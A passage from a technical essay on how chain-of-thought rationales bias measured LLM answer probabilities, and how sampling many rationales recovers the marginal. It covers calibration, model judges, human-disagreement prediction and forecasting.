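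Once the answer has settled, it rarely changes. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) took 379 rationales from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each at the first checkpoint where the model could give the correct answer, and continued each four times. All four continuations kept the answer in 348 cases, and at least two lost it in only 13.

### Why the average probability does not move

The probabilities in these experiments obey an exact rule. Write p_k(y) for the probability that a run ends in y, given the question and the first k tokens of the rationale. A run that has reached this point must produce some next token t, counting the marker that ends the rationale as a token. Splitting the probability according to that token gives

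p_k(y) = Σ_t p(t|x,z₁…z_k) P(Y = y|x,z₁…z_k,t) = E[p_{k+1}(y)|z₁…z_k].

On average, the answer's probability after the next token equals its current probability, which is the martingale property from the previous section. Applying this at each token, from P(y) at the start to p(y|x,z) at the end, shows that the final probabilities average to P(y). This holds only if the continuations use the same sampling settings as the original run.

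A more detailed version of the running example shows how certainty can grow while the average stays put. Suppose that half of all runs open with an algebraic approach, after which 90% of rationales argue for A. The other half open with trial and error, after which only 50% do. As before, A has a probability of 0.98 after a rationale that argues for it and 0.02 after one that argues for B. Then:

| Stage | Possible probabilities of A | Average | Average entropy |
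|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rationale | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.89 bits |
| After the opening | 0.884 (half of runs), 0.50 (half) | 0.692 | 0.76 bits |
| After the rationale | 0.98 (70% of runs), 0.02 (30%) | 0.692 | 0.14 bits |

The probability of A stays the same on average as the model writes its rationale, but it spreads out towards 0 and 1, where the model is almost certain that the answer is A or that it isn't. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so spreading them out around the same mean lowers it on average. Entropy can still rise in a particular run, as it does here, to 1 bit, after the model opens with trial and error.

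The size of the moves also determines the size of the bias. Each move averages zero whatever came before it, so the moves are uncorrelated, and their expected squares add up to the variance of the final value. In the example, the opening contributes 0.037 and the rest of the rationale 0.157, for a total of 0.194. This total is the variance between rationales for one answer, and summing it over both answers gives the bias of 0.387 from the previous section. The variance for an answer can't exceed P(y)(1 − P(y)), and reaches that limit only if every rationale ends in certainty. In the example, the limit is 0.213, and the variance is 91% of it.

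Bachmann and colleagues prove that, among runs that end in the correct answer, the expected probability of that answer never falls as the rationale grows. This seems to contradict the rule, but their average leaves out the runs that end in a wrong answer. If A is correct in the example, leaving out the runs that end in B gives A an average probability of 0.692 at the start, 0.745 after the opening and 0.972 after the rationale.

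The same selection occurs whenever an evaluator tracks the probability of the answer that the model eventually gave. On MathVista, *The Cost of Reasoning* found that this probability grew at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers. Selection alone would make it grow in both cases, so the similar rates are more informative than the growth itself. If the model's confidence had reflected whether the answer was correct, it should have grown faster for right answers.

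### Forcing an early answer measures something else

Sampling many continuations takes a lot of compute, so researchers often interrupt the rationale and have the model answer immediately. After each reasoning step, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) inserts the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and the model completes the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) cuts the rationale short in a similar way and converts the model's scores for the options A to D into probabilities.

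The forced probability is p(y|x,z₁…z_k,stop), where "stop" is the text that ends the reasoning. It is the probability that the model answers y if its reasoning is cut off after k tokens. The probability from sampled continuations is the probability that the model answers y after reasoning to the end. Before the first token, the forced probability equals the direct probability p(y|x), whereas the probability from sampled continuations equals the marginal probability P(y). The two agree once the rationale is complete, provided the final answer has the same format in both cases.

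The forced probability therefore can't be a martingale in general. Its final values average to P(y), so a martingale would have to start at P(y). If A's direct probability is 0.60, as assumed earlier, the average forced probability must rise from 0.60 to 0.692 during the rationale.

The difference can be far larger. Suppose a model multiplies two six-digit numbers correctly in 99% of runs when it writes out the working, but almost never without it. If we force it to answer halfway through, its answer is nearly always wrong, even though it would nearly always reach the right product if it continued. Someone who relied on forced answers would conclude that the result was still uncertain, when it was almost certain from the start.

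*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which studies arithmetic, distinguishes whether the model can give the correct answer at a certain point from whether the answer remains correct at every later point. The researchers also had to discard cases in which the model ignored the demand for an answer and kept calculating. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, some interrupted rationales produced an answer even without the forcing text. The forced and unforced answers were both correct or both incorrect in 85.7% of these cases, so forcing is a reasonable but inexact approximation there.

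Forced answers can show when further reasoning stops changing the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) read the answer scores at the end of each reasoning step in several families of models. They typically found a sharp transition, often within a single step, from changing guesses to a stable and confident answer. Stopping at that boundary shortened rationales by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance, so the later steps seldom changed the answer. The boundary can come early even when the answer is wrong. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had settled on its eventual wrong option by the midpoint of the rationale in 33.8% of its reasoning errors. Neither study gives the marginal probability, because both follow rationales that the model has already begun.

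### Rationales that justify an answer already settled

Sometimes the model would give the same answer whatever rationale it wrote, and the rationale only justifies that answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an open-weight model that recommended walking to the car wash without working out how the car would get there. With its thinking mode on, the model still gave the wrong answer in 85% to 100% of runs, depending on the condition. A first attempt had suggested that thinking helped, but only because a 1,024-token limit cut off many rationales before the model answered.

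A rationale of this kind causes little bias in the reading, because the marginal probability is already close to 1 and the martingale has almost no room to move. The bias is large when a chance event early in the rationale determines the answer and the remaining text supports it. The two cases can look identical on the page, but new rationales sampled from the model can distinguish them, because in the second case some will support a different answer.

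Models tend to defend their starting point, and He and colleagues found that models with a stronger tendency to do so made less accurate forecasts.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied the extreme case, in which a model sees the answer first and then writes reasoning that leads to it. They used three measures of how much the rationale depends on the answer. The first counts distinctive words that the rationale shares with the answer. The second is the average drop in the entropy of the next token when the model can see the answer. The third is the fraction by which reading the rationale reduces the answer's surprisal (its negative log-probability). Telling the model not to reveal the answer reduced the shared words but increased the entropy drop, so the hidden answer influenced the writing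 more than before. A rationale can therefore depend heavily on an answer it never mentions, and a test that only masks the answer's words will miss this.

### When a valid derivation makes the answer certain

A defender of the single reading can object that good reasoning should produce certainty. Someone who has just worked out that 17 × 24 = 408 should be sure of it, and a model that stayed at 70% would be making a mistake. Peng and colleagues concede a version of this when they note that valid reasoning also makes an answer more predictable.

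The objection is right about correctness, but the probability measured after one rationale is still a poor estimate of the marginal. If 30% of runs contain a slip and end in another product, the model gives 408 in about 70% of runs, however sound any one derivation is. In the runs with a slip, the model usually assigns its wrong answer a probability just as close to 1.

Growing certainty also doesn't show that a derivation is valid. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves that answer entropy can fall without the probability of the true answer rising. In its tests of 16 open-weight models, the two were not reliably linked in base models, which have only been trained to predict text. Further training generally strengthened the link, but the link could weaken again on tasks too hard for the model. The objection is therefore most convincing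 for a well-trained model on problems that are not too hard for it.

Resampling can help distinguish a sound derivation from mere commitment to an answer, since sound steps should lead to the same answer again. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each response after 75% of its tokens and had the model generate the rest again. They tested five reasoning models on four mathematics and science benchmarks, and correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the rates were 95.5% for correct answers and 61.7% for wrong ones. The smallest gap was 45.0% against 37.5%. Because wrong answers also reappear often, a repeated answer is only moderate evidence of a sound derivation.

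Part of the gap would appear even if the first 75% had no influence. If A were correct in the running example, fresh runs would reproduce A 69% of the time and B 31%. The reproduction rate should therefore be compared with the answer's marginal probability. If B has a marginal probability of 0.31 but returns in 90% of continuations, the retained text has settled the answer, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

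An evaluator can learn which by editing the steps and the stated conclusion separately. If the answer depends on the steps, breaking a necessary step should lower its probability even when the conclusion stays in place, and the model should drop a false conclusion placed after sound steps if it reasons further. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* took 90 rationales that had reached the correct answer and inserted a sentence claiming to have found an error and naming a wrong answer instead. When the model had to answer immediately afterwards, it gave the inserted answer in 64.4% of cases and the correct one in 32.2%. So the model's answer mostly followed the last stated conclusion, even though it had been able to answer correctly just before the insertion. The model had no chance to check the claim, so a full test would also let it continue reasoning and count how often it returned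 to the correct answer.

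## What does the bias do to calibration, model judges and measures of disagreement?

Evaluators use answer probabilities to check calibration, to get graded scores from model judges and to predict how much people will disagree about a question. A rationale changes the results in all three cases, sometimes for the better. But the most detailed studies of these changes compare the direct probability with the conditional one, after one rationale at a time. They don't measure the marginal, so they can't show how much of each change would remain after averaging over many rationales. Researchers who work on forecasts and simulated surveys more often repeat each question, and their results provide part of the missing evidence.

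### Overconfidence in multiple-choice answers

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct. The ECE is the average size of this difference, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

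ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |acc_b − conf_b|.

Bin b holds n_b of the N answers, conf_b is their average confidence, and acc_b is the share that are correct. An ECE of 0 means confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

The bias from scoring a model's own answer directly affects this measure. Suppose the model treats every question on a test as in the running example. A is correct on 69.2% of the questions and B on 30.8%, and the rationales carry no information about which is correct. The marginal probability is then perfectly calibrated, because the model is right 69.2% of the time when it answers A and 30.8% of the time when it answers B. But after one rationale, 98% of the readings are 0.98, and only 57.7% of those answers are correct. The other 2% of readings are 0.02, and 42.3% of those answers are correct. Both bins are off by 0.403, so the ECE is 0.403. Average confidence exceeds accuracy by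 0.961 − 0.574 = 0.387, which is the bias calculated earlier for this example.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, looked for such overconfidence in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a benchmark with more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and the other asked the model to reason in at least three steps first. For both prompts, the researchers recorded the probability of the letter the model chose.

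All seven models were more confident after reasoning. They were also more accurate, but that can't fully explain the rise, because confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. The selection effect described earlier predicts this pattern if a model's wrong answers are mostly its less frequent ones. In the running example, the probability after one rationale is too high by 0.28 for the majority answer and by 0.63 for the minority answer. The pattern may also arise partly because right answers had higher probabilities to begin with, and so had less room to rise.

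The table shows the ECE for each model. The last two columns cover only the questions on which the model chose the same option with and without reasoning.

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoning | Same answer, direct | Same answer, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
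| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Over all questions, the ECE rose for five of the seven models and fell for the two from OpenAI. On the questions where a model gave the same answer under both prompts, it rose for all seven. Accuracy on those questions is the same under both prompts, so only the probabilities can have changed the ECE. GPT-4o's overall ECE therefore probably improved because reasoning corrected enough of its mistakes to narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

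Confidence rose in almost every subject. In subjects that need little reasoning, such as history and moral disputes, accuracy barely changed and often fell, but the models became much more confident in their wrong answers.

Two cases show that the probability after a rationale doesn't depend only on how well the rationale supports the answer. One question asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. The model wrote that bradycardia (a slow heartbeat) was a symptom, then correctly chose it as the answer, with a probability about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly. In the other case, the model gave a wrong option a probability of 94% after a coherent but mistaken rationale, whereas sound reasoning usually led to more than 99%. The conditional probability can thus carry some information about whether the answer is correct, but an evaluator who treats everything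 above 90% as "confident" would miss it.

Fu and colleagues do not describe sampling rationales repeatedly. In their figures, the conditional probability is often worse calibrated than the direct one, but it remains unclear whether the marginal would be better calibrated than either. The models they tested are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### Narrower scores from model judges

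A model judge's score distribution is much narrower when the model writes an explanation before its verdict. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three smaller open models as judges, with and without a short explanation first. They used RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates each response separately from 1 to 9. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise score distribution was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 0.8 and 0.3 points on the original scale. They measured the spread for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B in three judging formats on both test sets, and it was narrower after an explanation in all 12 cases.

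The lost spread contained useful information. When the researchers compared responses by their average scores, judges that wrote no explanation were more accurate in 30 of 40 scoring comparisons. On RewardBench, leaving out the explanation raised pointwise accuracy across the four models by 6.5 percentage points with average scores, but by only 1.4 points with the single most likely score. The gain was concentrated in the smaller models. With average scores, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 72.7% to 79.3%, and GPT-4o only from 87.4% to 88.0%. The 40 comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from four models and four of the five test categories belong to RewardBench.

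Explanations usually helped in pairwise ranking, where the judge sees both responses and picks the better one. Without an explanation, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The exception was GPT-4o on RewardBench, which did slightly better without an explanation. When a weak judge makes a difficult comparison, the benefit of reasoning can easily outweigh the loss of spread in its answer probabilities.

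These results don't establish that a reasoning judge has less varied opinions, because the researchers decoded each explanation greedily and measured only the spread of scores after it. If S is the judge's score, its full variance has two parts:

Var(S) = E_z[Var(S|z)] + Var_z(E[S|z]).

The first term is the average variance of the score after a given rationale, and the second is the variance of the average score across rationales. Suppose half of a judge's rationales lead to an average score of 7 and half to an average of 5, and the standard deviation after any one rationale is 0.3. The full standard deviation is then √(0.09 + 1), or about 1.04 points. That is larger than GPT-4o's 0.8 points without an explanation, even though measuring after any one rationale gives 0.3.

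The average score is less prone to bias than the spread. The evaluator sets the value of each digit in advance, so the average after one sampled rationale is an unbiased estimate of the judge's average over all rationales. The estimate can still be very noisy. The judge in the example would rate two equally good responses two points apart in half of all comparisons. A greedy rationale isn't a random draw, so the average after it may also be biased.

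Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try combining many reasoning runs, but their pairwise experiments are similar. Judges' verdicts often depend on the order in which they see two responses, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B wrote an explanation each time and could declare a tie. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when the researchers took the most likely verdict from each run and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the two probability distributions first and then took the most likely verdict. The two runs had different prompts, so this average isn't the marginal for either prompt, but the result shows how much information can be lost by keeping only the verdict from each run.

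*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) reports that a judge's estimated scores correlate more closely with human scores as the number of queries grows. Repetition reduces random noise from any source, so this result alone doesn't show how much of the noise comes from differences between rationales.

### Predicting how people disagree

People often disagree about a label because the question is ambiguous, and many researchers want a model's probabilities to match the distribution of human answers. A rationale that commits the model to one option should make the match worse. The same judge experiments provide weak evidence for this. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human verdicts each, the spread of GPT-4o's pairwise scores correlated with the spread of the human verdicts at 0.27 without an explanation and 0.19 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B's pointwise scores, the correlation instead rose from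 0.14 without an explanation to 0.21 with one.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had far more human data for each item and found that reasoning usually improved the match. They used ChaosNLI, a set of about 4,600 deliberately ambiguous items with 100 annotators each. The task in two of its three parts, MNLI and SNLI, is to decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. The task in the third, αNLI, is to choose the better of two explanations for a sequence of events. They measured the answer distributions of seven open reasoning models before and after a rationale.

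They measured the fit with the Jensen–Shannon distance. To calculate it, they averaged the two distributions, took the KL divergence of each from that average, and took the square root of the mean of the two divergences. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical. The distance fell after reasoning in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. On MNLI it fell for six of the seven models, although five of the seven became less accurate. If a rationale only committed the model to one answer, the fit should have worsened on such ambiguous items.

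This finding is hard to interpret because of how the researchers turned model outputs into probabilities. A model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token. The standard conversion, softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives the probabilities from which the software samples at a temperature of 1. Chen, Hu and colleagues instead divided each option's logit by the sum of the options' logits. They argued that softmax distorts the entropy of the original scores, and noted that the relevant logits were always positive and typically above 10. But the resulting values aren't the model's probabilities of giving each answer. For instance, adding 70 to every logit would leave the model's behaviour unchanged but would make the converted values more equal.

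An invented case shows how much depends on the conversion. Suppose human annotators split 60%, 30% and 10% over three options, and a rationale widens the model's lead for the most popular one:

| | Logits | Softmax | Distance from humans | Logits divided by their sum | Distance from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 30, 28, 28 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.22 |
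| After reasoning | 30, 20, 20 | above 0.999 for the first | 0.40 | 0.43, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.17 |

The model becomes almost certain, and its actual answer probabilities move away from the human distribution. Dividing by the sum flattens the values so much that this change looks like an improvement. This effect has not been proven to explain the reported gains, and some of them may come from rationales that led the model to the option most people preferred. But the gains aren't evidence that p(y|x,z) matches human disagreement better than p(y|x) does.

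The researchers did run a check with softmax, but only on MNLI and at a temperature of 10. That setting also flattens the distribution, giving 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 for the second row of the table. They used the check to measure how much of the variation in fit came from the model and how much from the rationale, so it doesn't show whether the fit improves with ordinary probabilities. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, used ordinary softmax when they trained judges to match distributions of human ratings. Using it here would have allowed a direct comparison.

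Other results from the ChaosNLI study don't depend on the conversion, because both methods leave the options in the same order. The researchers gave each of the seven models the rationales written by all seven, which produced 49 combinations per dataset. They used an analysis of variance to measure how much of the variation in results came from the model that wrote the rationale and how much from the model that read it. On MNLI, the writing model accounted for 99.5% of the variance in accuracy and the reading model for 0.1%. For the rank correlation between the model's ordering of the options and the human one, the shares were 13.1% and 71.1%. For the Jensen–Shannon distance, which does depend on the conversion, they were 8.7% and 83.3%.

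So the models largely adopted the conclusion of whatever rationale they read, but ranked the remaining options by their own tendencies. The rationale explained 18.4% of the variance in accuracy when the models had read 70% of the text and 65.2% at 90%. The researchers note that rationales typically end with an explicit conclusion. These percentages describe differences between averages over a whole dataset, so they don't mean that the rationale decided 99.5% of individual answers.

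The small probabilities left on the rejected options are a poor guide to what other rationales would conclude. In the running example, A has a probability of 0.02 after a rationale for B, although 70% of rationales support A. Chen, Hu and colleagues didn't measure the marginal probability, because their experiment didn't average over fresh rationales from the same model. They considered repeated runs unnecessary because a fixed prompt and rationale always produce the same logits, but this is true only of the conditional probability.

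### Forecasts and surveys with many runs

Forecasting offers the clearest comparisons between one run and many. A forecaster model gives a probability f that an event will happen, and the evaluator calculates the Brier score, (f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For several forecasts of the same event,

average of (f − o)² = (average f − o)² + variance of f.

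The average forecast therefore scores at least as well as the individual forecasts on average, and the improvement equals the variance of the individual forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) makes this argument and tests it on 1,610 questions. A single forecast per question had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the mean and median of ten forecasts both did substantially better. The scores of single forecasts also varied greatly between evaluations, even when averaged over all the questions.

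In a similar comparison, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten independent runs of GPT-5.1 combined with the search service Perplexity lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. Averaging ten runs is expected to lower the score by nine tenths of the variance between runs, so a drop of 0.010 implies that forecasts of the same event typically varied by about 10 percentage points around their mean. Some of this variation may come from differences in search results rather than in rationales.

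Logical consistency improved much more. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, and the average squared violation of this rule fell by 76%, from 0.047 to 0.011. If the runs were independent, about 85% of the original violation was random variation between runs, and the rest was a stable inconsistency that further averaging wouldn't remove. An evaluator who tested consistency with one run per question would have attributed the violation to the model's beliefs, when most of it was noise.

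The number of runs can also affect which system looks best. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained with different reward formulas on 965 questions. The median of five forecasts generally performed better than a single forecast. The main patterns broadly held, but some of the formulas changed rank.

Averaging also helps when a model predicts human disagreement directly. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, asked Qwen3-32B to reason about how annotators would rate a text and then write out the expected distribution of ratings. On all four of their datasets, the average of ten predicted distributions was closer to the human distribution than a single prediction. For sarcasm ratings, the distance fell from 1.00 to 0.91. Some improvement was nearly guaranteed, because under the distance measures they used, an average can't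 be further from the target than its components are on average. The size of the gain, around 10%, is therefore more informative than its direction. They also had a judge model score the steps of the ten rationales and kept only the prediction from the best one, but this brought almost no improvement.

In all these comparisons, the researchers averaged distributions or forecasts that the model stated, so they didn't estimate how often the model would give each answer. Simulated surveys come closer to estimating this, because each simulated respondent gives one answer after a new rationale, and the evaluator counts the answers.

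In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this approach to reproduce an unpublished 2010 Korean experiment that asked 52 young adults which instant noodles they would buy, and how many, under 12 promotions. They gave ten models the respondents' profiles and compared the models' distributions with the human ones. The average Jensen–Shannon measure of the difference between them was 0.264 when the models answered directly, 0.286 when they reasoned freely first and 0.290 when they followed a structured line of reasoning. These differences are small and come from a single consumer survey, but they are in the opposite direction to the ChaosNLI result.

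Moon and colleagues suggest that a rationale commits the model to one justification, which collapses the distribution of responses. But commitment within each run would narrow the distribution over runs only if different rationales also tended to reach the same answer. If half the rationales committed to one brand and half to another, the simulated survey would still show an even split, however certain the model was at the end of each run. If most rationales reached the same answer, the marginal itself would be narrower than the direct distribution, and more sampling would measure it more precisely without bringing it any closer to the human one.

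## How does sampling many rationales recover the marginal?

The sum that defines the marginal has far too many terms to compute, but the evaluator can estimate it by asking the question repeatedly, sampling a new rationale each time, and averaging the answer probabilities. This is called a Monte Carlo estimate. As in an opinion poll of a large population, the typical error depends on the number of samples and how much they vary, not on how many rationales are possible.

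### The procedure

1. Fix the model version, the prompt and the decoding settings, including the maximum length.
2. Draw n rationales independently. Start every run from the question alone, with a new random seed.
3. After each rationale, either let the model answer and record the answer, or record the probability of every option.
4. Map equivalent answers to one label, and give runs without a usable answer a label of their own.
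5. For each label, average the results over the n runs.
6. Report the averages together with n, the settings and the standard error.

In the running example, if 14 of 20 runs end in A and six end in B, the estimated probability of A is 0.70. The standard error is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of the number of runs, here about 0.10. The true value of 0.692 is well within one standard error of the estimate.

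The runs must be independent because copies add no information. Twenty runs with the same seed may produce the same rationale twenty times. Repeating the question within one conversation doesn't give independent runs either, because the model conditions each new answer on the earlier ones.

Merging equivalent answers can change which answer is most frequent. Suppose three of ten runs end in "8/5", three in "1.6" and four in "2". Without merging, "2" is the most frequent answer, although six runs gave the other value. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* uses a fixed parser that puts numbers into a standard form and maps letters to options. An evaluator who records probabilities instead of answers has to sum them over all strings that count as the same answer, which is practical only when there are few such strings.

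Runs that hit the length limit or end in unreadable output are also outcomes of the process. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* assigns them to a null category, so that the shares add up to one. Leaving them out can distort the result. Suppose the running example is sampled 1,000 times, and a length limit cuts off half of the 308 runs that would have ended in B and none of the others. The shares are then 0.692 for A, 0.154 for B and 0.154 for no answer. If the evaluator drops the unfinished runs, A rises to 692/846, or 0.82. If the null share is reported instead, a reader can work out that A would have had between 0.692 and 0.846 without the limit.

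An evaluator can also calculate the entropy from the estimated shares, but Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues note that this estimate is biased for any finite number of runs, although the bias disappears as the number grows. The estimate is too low on average. After a single run, one answer has a share of 1, so the estimated entropy is always zero. In the running example, the true value is 0.89 bits, and the average estimate is 0.43 bits from two runs and about 0.84 from 16, the number both papers used.

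### Which marginal do the decoding settings define?

Each temperature defines a different marginal for the same model and question, and each of these marginals is correct. Suppose a single token determines whether the rationale argues for A or B, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.845 and 0.155, and the marginal probability of A rises from 0.692 to 0.845. At a temperature of 2, the marginal probability of A is 0.578.

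Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how temperature affects the probability of a correct answer. They gave four open models problems in programming, mathematics and theory of mind, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. In nearly all cases, the success probability for a question either started at 1 and fell towards zero as the temperature rose, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then fell. It starts at 0 or 1 because a model always gives the same answer at a temperature of zero. On harder questions, the range of temperatures that gave at least half of the best success rate was narrower, though it shrank only with the logarithm of the difficulty.

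The best temperature for a single run may not be the best for a vote over many runs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* that single answers to mathematics problems tended to become less accurate as the temperature rose. But the most frequent answer over very many runs became more accurate, often up to a temperature near 1. With few runs, lower temperatures worked better because the most frequent answer became clear sooner.

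They used this to design a method that starts with five runs, raises or lowers the temperature depending on the gap between the two leading answers, and takes a vote over all the runs. With 40 runs per question, the method raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.5% to 64.3%, averaged over ten starting temperatures. But because the method pools runs from different temperatures, each answer's share of the runs does not estimate its marginal probability at any one temperature.

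Lowering the temperature to get steadier measurements is a similar mistake. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the new temperature. In one of his examples, a model takes a true/false test, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. Its expected score is 2/3 at temperature 1 but 3/4 at temperature 0, and the variance between questions is about five times as large at temperature 0.

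Truncated sampling can make an answer impossible to sample. Suppose the model would reach a rare answer only by opening with a token with probability 0.04, while another token has probability 0.96. With top_p at 0.95, the software keeps only the likelier token, so the rare answer never appears, however many times the model runs. Truncation is therefore especially risky for an evaluator looking for rare behaviour.

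The token limit also affects accuracy. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) report that, with ordinary sampling, Qwen3-4B scored 29% on MATH-500 with a limit of 2,048 tokens, 45% with 4,096 and 71% with 8,192. Presumably, many runs with the lower limits ended before the model could answer.

The right sampling settings are usually the ones the model will run with when deployed. Some providers do not let the evaluator choose them. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, ignores any values set for temperature, top_p and top_k (a limit on the number of candidate tokens). An evaluator who requests a temperature of 0.7 may therefore report a setting that was never applied.

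### Counting answers or averaging probabilities

Step 3 of the procedure offers a choice between two estimators. If y_i is the answer in run i, the counting estimator is the share of runs that end in y:

P̂_count(y) = (1/n) Σ_i 1{y_i = y},

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The averaging estimator uses the conditional probabilities instead:

P̂_avg(y) = (1/n) Σ_i p(y|x,z_i).

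Both estimates are unbiased. A run ends in y with probability P(y), so each term in the first sum has an expected value of P(y). Each term in the second sum has the same expected value, which is the fixed-answer reading discussed earlier. Averaging n such terms leaves the expected value unchanged.

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, used the averaging estimator in an experiment where they knew the correct probabilities. They built networks of 100 linked yes/no variables and trained small language models from scratch on samples from them. Each sample showed only some of the variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. They then asked the models for the probability of one variable in such a pair given the other. A model either answered directly or first generated values for other variables, in which case the researchers estimated the marginal by averaging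 its final probability over ten sampled sets of values. When the training samples had covered clusters of closely linked variables, the averaged probabilities were closer to the truth than the direct ones. With other kinds of training data, the intermediate steps did not help.

The two estimators differ in how noisy they are. The law of total variance splits the variance of a single counted answer into two parts:

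P(y)(1 − P(y)) = E_z[p(y|x,z)(1 − p(y|x,z))] + Var_z[p(y|x,z)].

The first part comes from drawing an answer after the rationale, and the second from drawing the rationale. Averaging uses the exact answer probabilities, so it removes the first part and keeps the second. Because the first part can never be negative, averaging is never noisier than counting with the same number of rationales. For A in the running example,

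0.2131 = 0.0196 + 0.1935.

Averaging therefore reduces the variance by only 9%, so averaging over 100 rationales is about as precise as counting the answers from 110. The reduction depends on how strongly the rationale determines the answer, as the table shows for other cases with the same marginal probability of 0.692.

| Probability of A after a rationale for A, and for B | Variance per run, counting | Variance per rationale, averaging | Saving |
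|---|---|---|---|
| 0.692 and 0.692 | 0.213 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.80 and 0.44 | 0.213 | 0.027 | 87% |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.213 | 0.194 | 9% |
| 1 and 0 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0% |

In the first three rows, 70% of rationales argue for A, compared with 69.2% in the last row. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) makes the assumption shown in the last row, that the rationale fully determines the answer. Under this assumption, the marginal probability of an answer is the total probability of the rationales that lead to it, and the two estimators are identical.

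Averaging helps least when the rationale determines the answer, which is also when answer probabilities measured after a single rationale are most misleading. Only sampling more rationales can reduce the remaining noise.

For tests in which a model answers without reasoning, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability of the correct token, because this removes all the random variation in the model's answers. In his example with questions of evenly spread difficulty, this cuts the variance of the test score by two thirds. When an answer requires a chain of thought, he recommends running each question several times instead.

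Averaging works well for some rare answers and badly for others. Suppose an answer has a marginal probability of 0.001. If its probability is 0.001 after every rationale, averaging gives the exact value from a single rationale, whereas counting will probably miss the answer in 100 runs. But if one rationale in 1,000 makes the answer certain and the rest rule it out, both methods will miss it about 90% of the time with 100 rationales. When that happens, every probability in the average is zero, so there is no sign that the answer is possible.

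If the software returns log-probabilities computed before it applies the temperature, the evaluator has to adjust the answer probabilities to the temperature used to sample the rationales. Otherwise the average combines rationales sampled at one temperature with answer probabilities computed at another.

### When only counting is possible

Counting needs only the final answers, so it works even when the provider hides the rationale. It is the only option when the interface does not return log-probabilities, as is the case for OpenAI's current models when they reason. A contributor to the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* writes that none of the company's reasoning models have offered log-probabilities since o1-preview.

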